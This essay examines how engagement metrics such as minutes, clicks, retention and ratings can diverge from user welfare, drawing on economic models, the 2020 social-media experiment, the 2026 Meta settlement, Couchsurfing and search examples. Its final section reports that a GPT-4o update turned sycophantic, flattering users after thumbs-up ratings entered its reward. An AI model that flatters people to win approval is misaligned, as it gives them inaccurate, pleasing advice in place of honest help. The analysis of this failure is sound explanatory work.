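net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose an item is worth 2, her alternative is worth 1, and q is 0.9, so she wants ten items. The table shows what happens as a company makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Pull of the content (p) | Items she wants | Items after that | Items the company records | Her net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
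| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Suppose the engineers start at p = 0.5 and test a version that favours cliffhangers, which raises p to 0.8. Sessions get 27% longer, so the company counts the A/B test as a success and releases the change, even though her benefit has fallen by a third. Another round takes p to 0.9, and sessions grow again. One more takes it to 0.95, where she can expect to lose 9 by opening the app, so this loyal user stops opening it and deletes her account after a long run of what the company saw as improvements.

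In the model, sessions are longest just before that collapse, at p = 10/11, where she sees 20 items and gains nothing. This result doesn't depend on the specific numbers. As long as she still gains something from a visit, a little more pull will always lengthen it without driving her away, so a company that changes only the pull and maximises session length will reduce her benefit to zero.

Suppose the company improves its content instead, with p at 0 and q at 0.95. She again sees 20 items, but now she wants all of them and gains 20. The company's record of her session is the same in both cases.

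More pull can be good for the user, because gripping content is often better content. If each item's value rises with p, from 2 towards 2.4, her benefit rises from 10 to a peak of 11 at p = 0.5, then falls. Session length keeps rising until p is about 0.93, when her benefit has again fallen to zero.

More use can mean less benefit even when the user isn't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that if the content that maximises engagement isn't the best available for the user, it must either have more pull or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If q rises to 0.95 but the value of an item drops to 1.3, she sees 20 items instead of 10 and gains 6 instead of 10. An assistant that spreads one answer over several replies would have the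 same effect.

The company in this model wants only to make its users happy. It fails because it treats what people do as evidence of what they want, so removing the advertising wouldn't fix the problem. The model is theoretical, so it shows what can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. It also makes the generous assumption that people correctly predict how a typical visit will turn out.

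### What engagement misses about unusual tastes

Recommenders can serve people with unusual tastes poorly even if no content is especially tempting. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that shows two items at each visit, from which the user picks one or neither. Popular items are fairly good for everyone. A few people value niche items highly, while the rest mildly dislike them, and the average value is zero. The platform can learn who likes niche items only by showing them to people and seeing what they choose.

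Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans of a niche item are rare enough, the policy with the highest engagement never shows it to anyone. Suppose a popular item is worth 1 and one user in a hundred is a fan. Their formulas imply that a user who sees two popular items picks one on 84% of visits. If the platform swaps one for a niche item, a non-fan picks something on 76% of visits, while a fan picks something almost every time. So on the first visit, the swap lowers engagement by about 9 percentage points for each of 99 users and raises it by about 15 points for one.

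That one person values the niche item at 99. Engagement measures only whether she chose something, and she already did on most visits, so the metric misses nearly all of her gain.

Besbes and colleagues propose an alternative policy that starts by showing one item of each type. After each choice, it updates its estimate of how likely the user is to be a fan, and it drops the niche item if that estimate falls below its starting value. The results depend on how much weight the platform gives to later visits.

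| Weight on each visit relative to the one before | Change in engagement | Change in average user benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the present visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

A patient platform could therefore raise average benefit by half while giving up about a thousandth of its engagement. It would only need to explore for a while and would not have to measure benefit.

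On a first visit, a non-fan's benefit falls by about a quarter, and the average rises only because each fan gains so much. The model also assumes that the rarer the fans are, the more each of them values the item, which guarantees that a tiny group can outweigh everyone else. Besbes and colleagues relaxed this assumption in simulations with other distributions of value, in which the platform did not know the values in advance. In many of those settings, showing only popular items still raised engagement very little and reduced benefit a good deal. The exact 53% shouldn't be applied to a real service.

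### An experiment on unwanted use

Estimating how much use people would rather avoid takes an experiment. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports one run in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

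One randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is partly a habit, since using the apps less for a few weeks made people want them less afterward.

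A second, independent randomization gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily time limits, which took effect the following day and usually couldn't be overridden on the spot. Although nobody paid them to use it, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept them through the final weeks. Average use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks. Their willingness to pay for limits on their own use suggests that they expected to make later choices they didn't endorse in advance.

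Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model of habit and self-control problems to these results to estimate what share of all use self-control problems cause. The model implies that without these problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction. This is larger than the 22-minute reduction from the limits because the effect builds over time, as using the apps too much one day makes them more tempting the next.

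The 22-minute figure comes directly from the experiment, while the 48-minute figure depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade. The participants had also volunteered, in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. Other likely errors would make the estimate too low. The modelled effect grew when Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to better match the country's population, and they left out the possibility that one person's use draws in friends.

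The 31% is an average, and a product team that looks only at it would miss large differences between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief published six years after the experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

Using the apps less made people feel only a little better. The paid group's overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better and were less distracted. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant. The brief also cites a 2025 paper that found deactivating Facebook or Instagram for a further five weeks improved well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations. Short-form video has spread across most of these apps since 2020, so the share of unwanted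 use today could be quite different.

### The case for engagement

A defender of engagement metrics can accept all of this and still think that clicks, minutes and return visits are the best guide a company has. Someone who spends an hour on a site gives up whatever else she could have done with that hour, whereas a survey answer commits her to nothing. People who have opened the same app for years have also had many chances to find out whether it's worth their time. In the 2020 experiment, about 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and most said their phones made their lives better.

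The brief estimates the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. That is roughly 27 cents for each unwanted hour, so most of those hours are only slightly worse than whatever people would have done instead. The brief also cites estimates that a single platform benefits American users by between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. Allcott and colleagues state explicitly that overuse doesn't imply that social media harms its users overall.

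Companies also compete to keep people coming back. A company can fool someone with a misleading title once, but if she keeps being disappointed she will go elsewhere, and a company that tracks retention will notice. The two-preference model supports this. When p reaches 0.8, a second user whose alternative is worth 1.5 instead of 1 expects to lose by visiting and stops, while the first user continues. Fewer users remain, but their average session is longer. Kleinberg and his co-authors recommend watching for this combination because it distinguishes content that hooks people from content they value.

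The objection that this is paternalistic is harder to answer with data. Somebody has to decide which of a person's preferences is the real one, and the model assumes it is the considered one. But a man who intends to watch a documentary and watches football instead hasn't necessarily made a mistake. He may have realised he was tired. If engineers rank the documentary higher because they think he ought to want it, they replace his judgement with their own, and they do the same to millions of other users who never asked them to.

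There is also direct evidence that recommendations help people find things to watch. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modelled how two million US Netflix users chose among about 7,000 titles. They checked the model against an experiment that randomly changed how prominently Netflix showed different kinds of titles. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with the experiment's results. The researchers then used the model to estimate how viewing would change if Netflix replaced its recommender.

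| Replacement for Netflix's current recommender | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| The type of algorithm Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

The first two replacements would also narrow the range of titles people watch. This differs from the model in which engagement favours showing everyone the same popular items. The difference probably arises because the titles that gained most at Netflix appeal to a sizeable group, so the system can easily find their audience. Very niche titles gained less, as Besbes and colleagues would predict.

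Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people who are recommended a title are so much more likely to watch it than the average person who isn't. About 51% of the difference arises because the system picks people who were already inclined to watch it. Another 7% is the effect a recommendation would have on anybody. The remaining 42%, about six times as much, comes from good matching, because the recommendation moves these particular people more than it would move others.

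That is encouraging for the defence but incomplete. The study counts whether someone watched a title for at least a set number of minutes that day, so it measures choices, not welfare. A system that learned which people can't resist a cliffhanger would also do well on matching. Zielnicki and colleagues say higher retention should reflect greater benefit to customers, but they decline to make precise claims about what the recommendations are worth to users. Five of the six researchers were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

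### Where each argument holds

Kleinberg and his co-authors show that a company can safely maximise engagement if none of its content has much pull and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose p never exceeds 0.1 and every item is worth within 0.05 of 2. A user who could have gained about 10 from a ten-item session then loses at most about 1.2 when the company maximises session length instead of her benefit. This guarantee weakens quickly as the pull increases. A catalogue of recipes might meet the conditions, but an endless feed that mixes friends' news with clips from strangers probably doesn't.

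Return visits are a good way to detect when a product is bad enough to leave, but they are much less useful for detecting when it has become worse and is still worth opening. In the table above, the user keeps coming back as her benefit falls from 10 to 1. Retention shows that she gains something, but a company needs other evidence to find out how much.

The check also assumes that people can leave freely and judge their own habits well. Participants in the 2020 experiment judged their habits fairly well. The control group underestimated its future use by only 4%, and participants predicted how long the effects of the payments would last. But they hardly acted on that knowledge. In the weeks before the payments began, their reduction in use was only 12% of what the fitted model predicts for people who fully take habit into account.

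People are much less free to leave a social network than a streaming service, which is one reason to trust return visits more at Netflix than at Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) found that users report a benefit from social media when they consider only their own use, but that the total turns negative once the harm to people who don't use it is included. Someone may wish a platform didn't exist but still visit it every day because all her friends are there and being left out would be worse.

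Paternalism is a serious objection to a company deciding what is good for its users, but a weak one to the time limits in the experiment, because participants set those limits themselves and could have ignored them. The brief suggests a similar test for product features, based on whether a feature makes people want to allow themselves more time in future or to restrict it. Both kinds of feature increase the time people spend, but only the second kind gives them a reason to want protection from their own later choices.

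Asking people wouldn't help the niche fan, though. She has never seen the item she would have loved, so she sets no limits, reports no regret, and picks something popular on 84% of her visits.

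## Holding attention or sending people elsewhere

Time spent is an easy success metric to adopt because the company's servers record it for every user without a survey. In *A Needed Shift in Industry Values* (2013), Justin Rosenstein, a co-founder of the work-management software company Asana, said that companies choose minutes or page views because they are easiest to measure, not out of malice. He said he would much prefer a product that people used for five minutes a day to one they used for twenty, if the five minutes made them happier, because they could then get back to their lives. OpenAI has made a similar argument about ChatGPT.

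To act on that preference, a company has to find out what people gain from the product. Much of that gain may come after they close it, and the number of minutes they spend using it doesn't measure this later gain.

### Minutes as a target at Meta

In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, went on trial in a federal court in Oakland, California. Four states, representing a larger group, accused it of designing both apps to be addictive to children and of hiding the risks. Meta denied this.

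The first witness in the states' trial against Meta was Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at the company. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports his testimony that Meta consistently put profit ahead of safety. He said it focused on how often people visited and how long they stayed, even when this harmed their mental health, because Meta earns nothing from people when they aren't using the app. He also described a culture obsessed with increasing the number of users (NPR, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026).

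Meta bars children under 13. Béjar also said the company had some of the most sophisticated technology in the world for detecting fake accounts, but "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of users it suspected of being under 13, as ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026) quotes him.

The trial ended in its second week, before Mark Zuckerberg could testify, so no jury decided how far the pursuit of users' time had shaped the apps. Béjar knew the company from the inside, but he is also one of its most prominent critics. His account also fits some years less well than others. In 2018, Facebook adopted a metric that its executives expected to reduce time spent on the site, and time spent did fall.

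Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record on child safety. The states questioned him about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. According to NPR, the states accused him of promoting it in public although very few teenagers used it.

A company may get very different results depending on how it judges such a feature. Suppose 1% of teenagers turn on a reminder and each of them then uses the app for 20 minutes less a day. The feature works well for those who use it, and it may earn good publicity, but average daily use among all teenagers falls by only 12 seconds. The time-limit tool that Allcott and colleagues tested in 2020 had far wider uptake, but its users had help with the settings and couldn't dismiss a limit with a tap, as people can with a nudge.

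### What the settlement limits

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours, according to NPR, though many reports from that day call it a proposal. It took effect on 27 August.

The table shows four of the settings for users under 18. Its sources are *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) and *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (Meta, 2026).

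| Setting | On by default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram | Yes | A parent |
| Block on the apps from midnight to 6 a.m. | Yes | A parent |
| Feed without personalised recommendations | No | The teenager, or a parent who wants to require it |
| Autoplay turned off | No | The teenager, or a parent who wants to require it |

Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block. Teenagers will also get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use and when they reach 60 and 90 minutes in a day. An independent auditor will assess for five years whether Meta has put the protections in place and whether they work, and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

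Most of the terms last ten years. According to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026), the time limit and the night block last only five, unless other platforms adopt similar rules. In that case the daily limit also falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. (The Daily Journal reports a one-hour limit for the second five years without that condition, but the California Attorney General's Office and NPR both make it depend on the other platforms.)

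The settlement caps the time a teenager can spend on the apps, but the ranking system can keep choosing posts as before unless she or a parent opts out. Béjar told ABC News that this was like allowing somebody two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day, which doesn't make either less harmful. A teenager may put her phone down at the limit and still be distressed, he said, because the design leaves her craving more. He also complained that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm." He said that "Meta should be measured on effectiveness, not effort," and preferred the rules for checking ages because they come with numerical goals and independent testing.

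EPIC, a US privacy group, makes much the same objection in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). It calls the optional feed the agreement's most significant measure against compulsive use, but notes that Meta can still use data on people's behaviour to work out how to hold their attention.

The policy adviser Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat told Jackson that few people change default settings. She would have preferred to let teenagers choose the topics and people they want to see, because she thinks users dislike chronological feeds and are unlikely to pick one. The Twitter audit gives some reason to doubt that users dislike them, since its participants barely preferred the ranked tweets when asked about tweets one by one. Infobae's *Instagram dejará que los adolescentes desactiven el algoritmo* (2026) reports that Meta must offer a chronological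 feed to each new teenage account within ten days of detecting it, repeat the offer every 90 days unless the user turns the reminders off, and not preselect an answer.

Many teenagers will never reach the daily limit. In a research letter in *JAMA*, Dimitri Christakis and colleagues examined phone records from 1,803 young Android users, collected between November 2020 and August 2025. Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens* reports that a two-hour limit on Meta's apps would have affected 7.7% of them. Meta could still try to increase the minutes the other 92% spend on its apps without reaching the limit. The night block would affect about 78% of those who used Meta's apps, but they used the apps about as much between 10 p.m. and midnight, before the block starts, as between midnight and 6 a.m.

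naTemat's *Meta ma odciąć nastolatkom Instagram w nocy* notes that these figures come from older records and are estimates of whom the rules would reach, not of how the rules would change anyone's behaviour. Christakis and his co-author Lauren Hale have also served as expert witnesses in social media lawsuits.

The reported cost of the settlement ranges from $17 billion to $18 billion, mostly depending on whether it includes a separate deal with Texas worth about $1 billion. The states' figure covers only the joint settlement, while Meta's apparently includes the Texas deal. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) also counts both deals, for a total of about $18 billion.

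| Account | Guaranteed | Conditional on other platforms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The states | $12.1 billion | $5.0 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Meta | $12.7 billion | $5.3 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Difference | $0.6 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.9 billion |

The difference is close to the size of the Texas deal, and it is split between guaranteed and conditional money in about the same proportion as the rest. This is an inference from rounded figures, and PPC Land warns that the public numbers don't match one another. News Anyway's figure of $17.4 billion matches neither total because it adds the states' guaranteed sum to Meta's conditional one.

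Meta pays the sum guaranteed to the states over ten years, at about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue. Because the payment stays the same however long teenagers spend on the apps, it doesn't make an extra minute of their attention any less valuable to Meta.

A New Mexico court went further in some respects. The state did not join the settlement, and a judge there ordered Meta to pay $942 million and to limit minors to 90 hours a month, according to Stocktonia. New Mexico's attorney general called the settlement weaker than what his state had won, Fortune (2026) reported. The settlement is stricter on hours, though, because New Mexico's limit averages about three hours a day.

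Infobae reported that Instagram would introduce the chronological option and the time reminders in December 2026, and the two-hour limit and night block in 2027. The chronological option covers both the main feed and Reels, Instagram's short videos. As of early December, TikTok and YouTube had refused to commit to similar limits. Meta's apps accounted for only about a fifth of the social media time in Christakis's data. A two-hour limit that also covered Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube would have affected 63.1% of the teenagers. Researchers interviewed in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) said the settlement would be effective only if those companies joined.

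### Hours together at Couchsurfing

Couchsurfing is a website that matches travellers with people who offer them a free place to sleep. According to Tristan Harris's TED talk *How better tech could protect us from distraction*, the company aimed to create lasting, positive experiences between people who had never met, rather than judging itself by the number of matches. In 2007 it introduced a way to measure this.

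The company used the number of days a guest and host had spent together to estimate how many hours they had shared. It then asked both how good the experience had been, and subtracted the time people had spent on the website, which it treated as a loss to their lives. Harris says the company called the result "net orchestrated conviviality".

He doesn't give the exact arithmetic. One version, which counts each person's hours separately, would be:

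net good hours = H × (g + h) − S

Here H is the number of hours the guest and host spent together, g and h are the guest's and host's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and S is their combined time on the site.

Suppose a guest stays for two days, and the company estimates that she and her host spent ten hours a day together. She rates the stay 0.9 and he rates it 0.7. She spent three hours on the site looking for a place, and he spent one hour on the site.

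20 × (0.9 + 0.7) − (3 + 1) = 28

Now suppose designers make the profiles so entertaining that she browses for nine hours before booking the same stay. Her time on the site rises from 4 hours to 10, which a team that tracks time spent would record as a 150% improvement. On Couchsurfing's measure, the score falls from 28 to 22. For the score to return to 28, the longer search would have to lead her to a better host, with ratings of about 1.0 and 0.9.

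Staff could still go wrong by pursuing this number. Because it multiplies ratings by hours, a pleasant week scores far more than a wonderful evening, so staff might favour hosts who can take people for longer. And if the lowest rating is zero, a frightening stay counts no worse than a dull one. A company using such a score would need a separate guardrail for safety.

Joe Edelman, who worked at Couchsurfing in 2008, gives a similar account in Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Rebuilding Society on Meaning*. He writes that the company tried to maximise the meaningful time its users spent together, rather than any measure of transactions. He and Harris later built a campaign on the idea, called "Time Well Spent" in contrast to "Time Spent". The campaign became the Center for Humane Technology.

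Neither man says how long the company kept the measure, or gives figures on how it changed the website or whether stays improved. Their accounts, which come from two advocates, establish that a company collected this kind of data and took it seriously. Edelman has since become less hopeful that better metrics would be enough, and says he was naive to think in 2012 that the problem was technological. He allows that Couchsurfing may have been good for community for a while, but sees a much longer trend towards doing things alone.

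### When a search should end quickly

A search engine needs a different measure because a search can succeed in seconds and nobody wants to rate every query. A bug in Microsoft's Bing made the results worse but increased the number of queries, which shows that usage counts can mislead for search engines.

The total for a month has three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

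A session is a run of searches made close together, usually for one task. Suppose 1,000 people each search for something on 20 occasions a month and need two queries each time. The total is 40,000. With a bug, they need 2.3 queries each time:

1,000 × 20 × 2.3 = 46,000

The search engine now handles 15% more queries, although users have brought it no additional tasks. If it had 10% of all queries before and its rivals' numbers stay the same, its market share rises to about 11.3%. Revenue can increase too, because each repeated search shows another page of ads, and ads look more attractive beside poor results.

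In an A/B test, the company decides how many people see each version, so the number of users doesn't show which version people prefer. Queries per session is hard to interpret, because people may search less when they find the answer sooner or give up, and more when they are struggling or become curious. Sessions per user is easier to interpret, because people who find a search engine useful tend to come back with more questions. If the people in the example lost patience and came back only 16 times a month, the total would drop to 36,800, 8% below where it started. The loss would appear in sessions per user first, although a short test might end before people changed their habits.

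Clicks are a similarly unreliable measure of whether a search succeeded. Someone who looks up a pharmacy's opening hours may read them on the results page and leave. Search researchers call a search that succeeds without a click "good abandonment". In the logs, it looks much the same as when someone finds nothing useful and gives up.

Suppose 100 people look up a pharmacy's opening hours. On the old results page, 70 click a link. On a new page with the hours at the top, only 20 do. A team that judged the page by clicks would reject it. But if 15 people had to rephrase their search on the old page and only five did on the new one, the new page probably served them better. Even that isn't conclusive, because a wrong opening time would also end the search at once, and people would discover the error only when they got to the pharmacy.

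### Services that people hope to stop using

Sessions per user works as a success metric for search because people always have something else to look up. Someone who joins a dating app to find a partner hopes to stop needing it. When the app succeeds, it loses two members and its retention rate falls.

Harris claims in his talk that dating services measure success by the number of swipes. He would rather they counted the deep, fulfilling connections people make, as each person defines them. For a professional network, he suggests counting the job offers people were excited to get and subtracting the time they spent on the site.

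A hypothetical dating app shows how much this could cost a company. The app charges $20 a month, and 5% of its members leave each month because they are disappointed. Another 10% find a partner and leave each month under version A of the matching system, compared with only 5% under version B.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Members who leave each month | 15% | 10% |
| Average membership | 6.7 months | 10 months |
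| Revenue per member | $133 | $200 |
| Members who eventually leave with a partner | 67% | 50% |

Version B earns 50% more from each member by helping fewer of them. If the company chose between the two versions by retention or revenue per member, it would release B, even if nobody there intended to keep people single.

Reputation could reverse the result, because couples tell their friends how they met. If version A attracted 50% more new members, it would bring in as much money as B. But those friends may join months later, on whichever version the company is offering by then, so an A/B test wouldn't count them toward either version. The company could also charge a fee for each successful match, but it would have to find out which couples had stayed together.

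It would also have to decide what success means. Some members want to marry, others want company for the summer, and a few aren't sure. Asking them at sign-up would help, although people change their minds, sometimes because of who they meet. Couchsurfing collected ratings after stays of a few days, which would be too soon to learn much about a marriage.

### Knowing when not to recommend an outing

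An app that suggests outings has to consider the cost of getting there. If a video is disappointing, the viewer can close it, but a person who has driven across town for a bad meal can't get the evening back. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, define the net benefit of a trip as:

net benefit = enjoyment of the activity − cost of travel + chance factors

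The cost of an activity includes time and money, and it varies from person to person. Uğurel and Yabe propose two filters a recommender could apply before making a suggestion. One keeps an activity only if the probability of a non-negative net benefit exceeds a threshold. The other keeps an activity only if the user's expected regret stays below a limit, where regret is how much better off she would have been with the best available activity. If nothing passes, the system makes no suggestion and she chooses for herself.

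Suppose an app expects a woman to get 8 points of enjoyment from a famous restaurant, minus 6 for the trip, and 5 points from a nearby café, minus 1 for the trip. The expected net benefit is 2 for the restaurant and 4 for the café. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 4 for the restaurant and 2 for the café, the chance that going won't leave her worse off is 69% for the restaurant and almost 98% for the café.

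A system that ranks by enjoyment suggests the restaurant. Adding a 60% probability threshold doesn't change the suggestion, because both places pass and the system still ranks them by enjoyment. A 70% threshold excludes the restaurant, so she gets the café. A regret limit below 2 would also exclude the restaurant, since the café is worth 2 points more on average.

Stricter filters aren't always better, because the app makes fewer suggestions and people fall back on their own choices. If p is the chance that the app suggests something, the average outcome is:

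average benefit = p × benefit of a suggested trip + (1 − p) × benefit of a trip she chooses herself

Suppose a user's own choices are worth 5 on average, and an app's unfiltered suggestions are worth 6. With a moderate filter, the app makes suggestions worth 8 on average 70% of the time, and she chooses for herself the rest of the time, which gives an overall average of 7.1. A very strict filter raises the average value of a suggestion to 10 but allows suggestions only 10% of the time, so the overall average drops to 5.5. Uğurel and Yabe prove that, under their assumptions, a single level of strictness between the two extremes is best.

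They tested the filters in a simulated city with 250 travellers, who commuted to work by car and chose a leisure activity afterwards. The travellers differed in income, personality and how they made decisions. The recommenders learned from the travellers' feedback for 59 days, and the results come from day 60, averaged over five runs.

| Policy | Average net benefit | Trips with a net loss | Times the system made no suggestion | Travellers worse off than with no recommender |
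|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% | – |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 39.7% |
| Probability filter, 60% | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% | 32.2% |
| Regret filter | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% | 27.8% |

The standard recommender was barely better than no recommender. Its advantage of 0.037 was smaller than the variation in its results between runs, and it left almost as many travellers worse off as better off. The regret filter closed about half of the gap between the standard recommender and perfect knowledge. The figure in the paper's text is two-thirds, but the paper's table doesn't support that. The best regret limit was high enough that only about 5% of the regret values under the standard system exceeded it.

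More than a quarter of travellers ended up worse off even when the system had perfect information about their preferences. This was partly because it chose each trip without accounting for the congestion the trips would cause together.

Both filters withheld suggestions more often than the standard system did. A company that counted how many suggestions people accepted might well reject the filters for that reason, before it had learned anything about the trips.

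Uğurel and Yabe have tested the filters only on simulated travellers. They wrote the equations for what these travellers enjoy, so they could calculate the benefit of every trip, including trips nobody took. The travellers also gave feedback after every suggestion they followed. The invented evening app would have much less information about its users.

### Why outside results are hard to count

Real users often give no feedback after they leave. The company may not know whether a woman reached the café, and if she doesn't open the app for a week, she may have had a good time or stopped trusting it.

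It can ask her, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 60 of 100 Couchsurfing guests return the survey and 54 of them report a good stay. The company sees 90% satisfaction. If only half of the 40 silent guests had a good time, the true figure is 74%. Guests may also be generous to a host who gave them a free bed, especially if the host can see what they wrote. A survey can still be useful for comparing two versions of a site, as long as the bias is about the same in both. The bias will differ if one version makes unhappy people less likely to reply.

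The app's maker could rely less on surveys by tracking people's location, or by reading their messages and payment records, but it would then know far more about their lives than a company that counts minutes. The settlement with Meta raises a similar problem. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that checking ages would force Meta to collect much more data on all its users to protect some of them. A company could limit the intrusion by studying a small group of volunteers for a few weeks, but it would learn less about everyone else.

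Once a company has the data, it has to avoid taking credit for good hours that would have happened anyway. The guest in the Couchsurfing example might otherwise have enjoyed ten hours with other travellers in a hostel, and her host might have spent six good hours with friends. In that case, the stay added only 12 good hours, not 28. Harris says the measure counts hours that would never have existed without Couchsurfing, but his calculation doesn't subtract the good hours people would have had otherwise. To estimate those, a company could withhold its suggestions from a randomly chosen group and compare their evenings with everyone else's. Uğurel and Yabe used a simulation partly because withholding recommendations on a large scale raises ethical and commercial concerns.

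The commercial concern applies to the whole approach, because an advertising business earns less when people leave sooner, as Béjar told the court. Asana is in a better position because the organisations that pay for it want their staff to finish the work, so Rosenstein could say that ideally people would spend no time in his product.

Competition makes the loss harder to accept, because people who leave one app may open another. Meta used this argument to urge TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits. The argument served Meta's interests, but Christakis and Hale share the worry. It also applies to Couchsurfing's formula, which subtracts only the time people spend on Couchsurfing's own site, so an hour that moved to YouTube would count as saved.

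## How user feedback and return rates shape an AI assistant

The maker of an AI assistant can collect opinions within seconds through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every reply, whereas Couchsurfing had to survey its members to find out whether a stay had gone well. The assistant's servers also record who comes back the next day. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT partly on such ratings and has tracked return visits since 2023. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version that test users had liked, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

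### How several reward signals combine

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned to produce text and fine-tunes it on ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to prompts and the training system scores them and adjusts the model accordingly.

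Each score combines several reward signals, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, but its account includes neither the weights nor the formula. The simplest possibility is a weighted sum of the signals' scores, much as a feed's ranking score is a weighted sum of predicted actions.

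Suppose someone asks a model about her plan to open a café, and it drafts two replies. One points out that the rent would exceed her likely sales, and the other calls the plan inspired. A primary signal representing accuracy and usefulness has a weight of 1. The team then adds a signal trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

| | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the primary signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
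| Score on the thumbs signal | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reward if the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Reward if the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.8 | 1.12 | 1.22 |

Once the weight on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings passes 0.6, training favours flattery. The primary signal still has a weight of 1, but it no longer determines which reply scores higher.

Several small changes can together make the flattering reply win. At a weight of 0.35, the thumbs signal gives the flattering reply an advantage of 0.175, which is too little to overcome the frank reply's lead of 0.3. Suppose another team adds a different signal that favours agreeable replies by the same amount. Each change looks harmless when tested alone, but together they give the flattering reply an advantage of 0.35, which is enough to overcome that lead. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them into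 one model, though it also evaluates the combined model before launch.

Staff can't adjust these weights as quickly as a feed's, because training builds them into the model. The model then writes differently for everyone, including people who never rate a reply. To undo the change, the company has to retrain the model or go back to an older version.

People who rate often also have more influence than others. If ten people out of a hundred rate ten replies a month and the other ninety rate one each, the ten frequent raters supply 100 of the 190 ratings. A model trained on all the ratings will fit their preferences more closely than their share of users would justify.

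### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general. OpenAI called these findings an early assessment and reported no test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so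 it is uncertain how much that signal contributed.

Before launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

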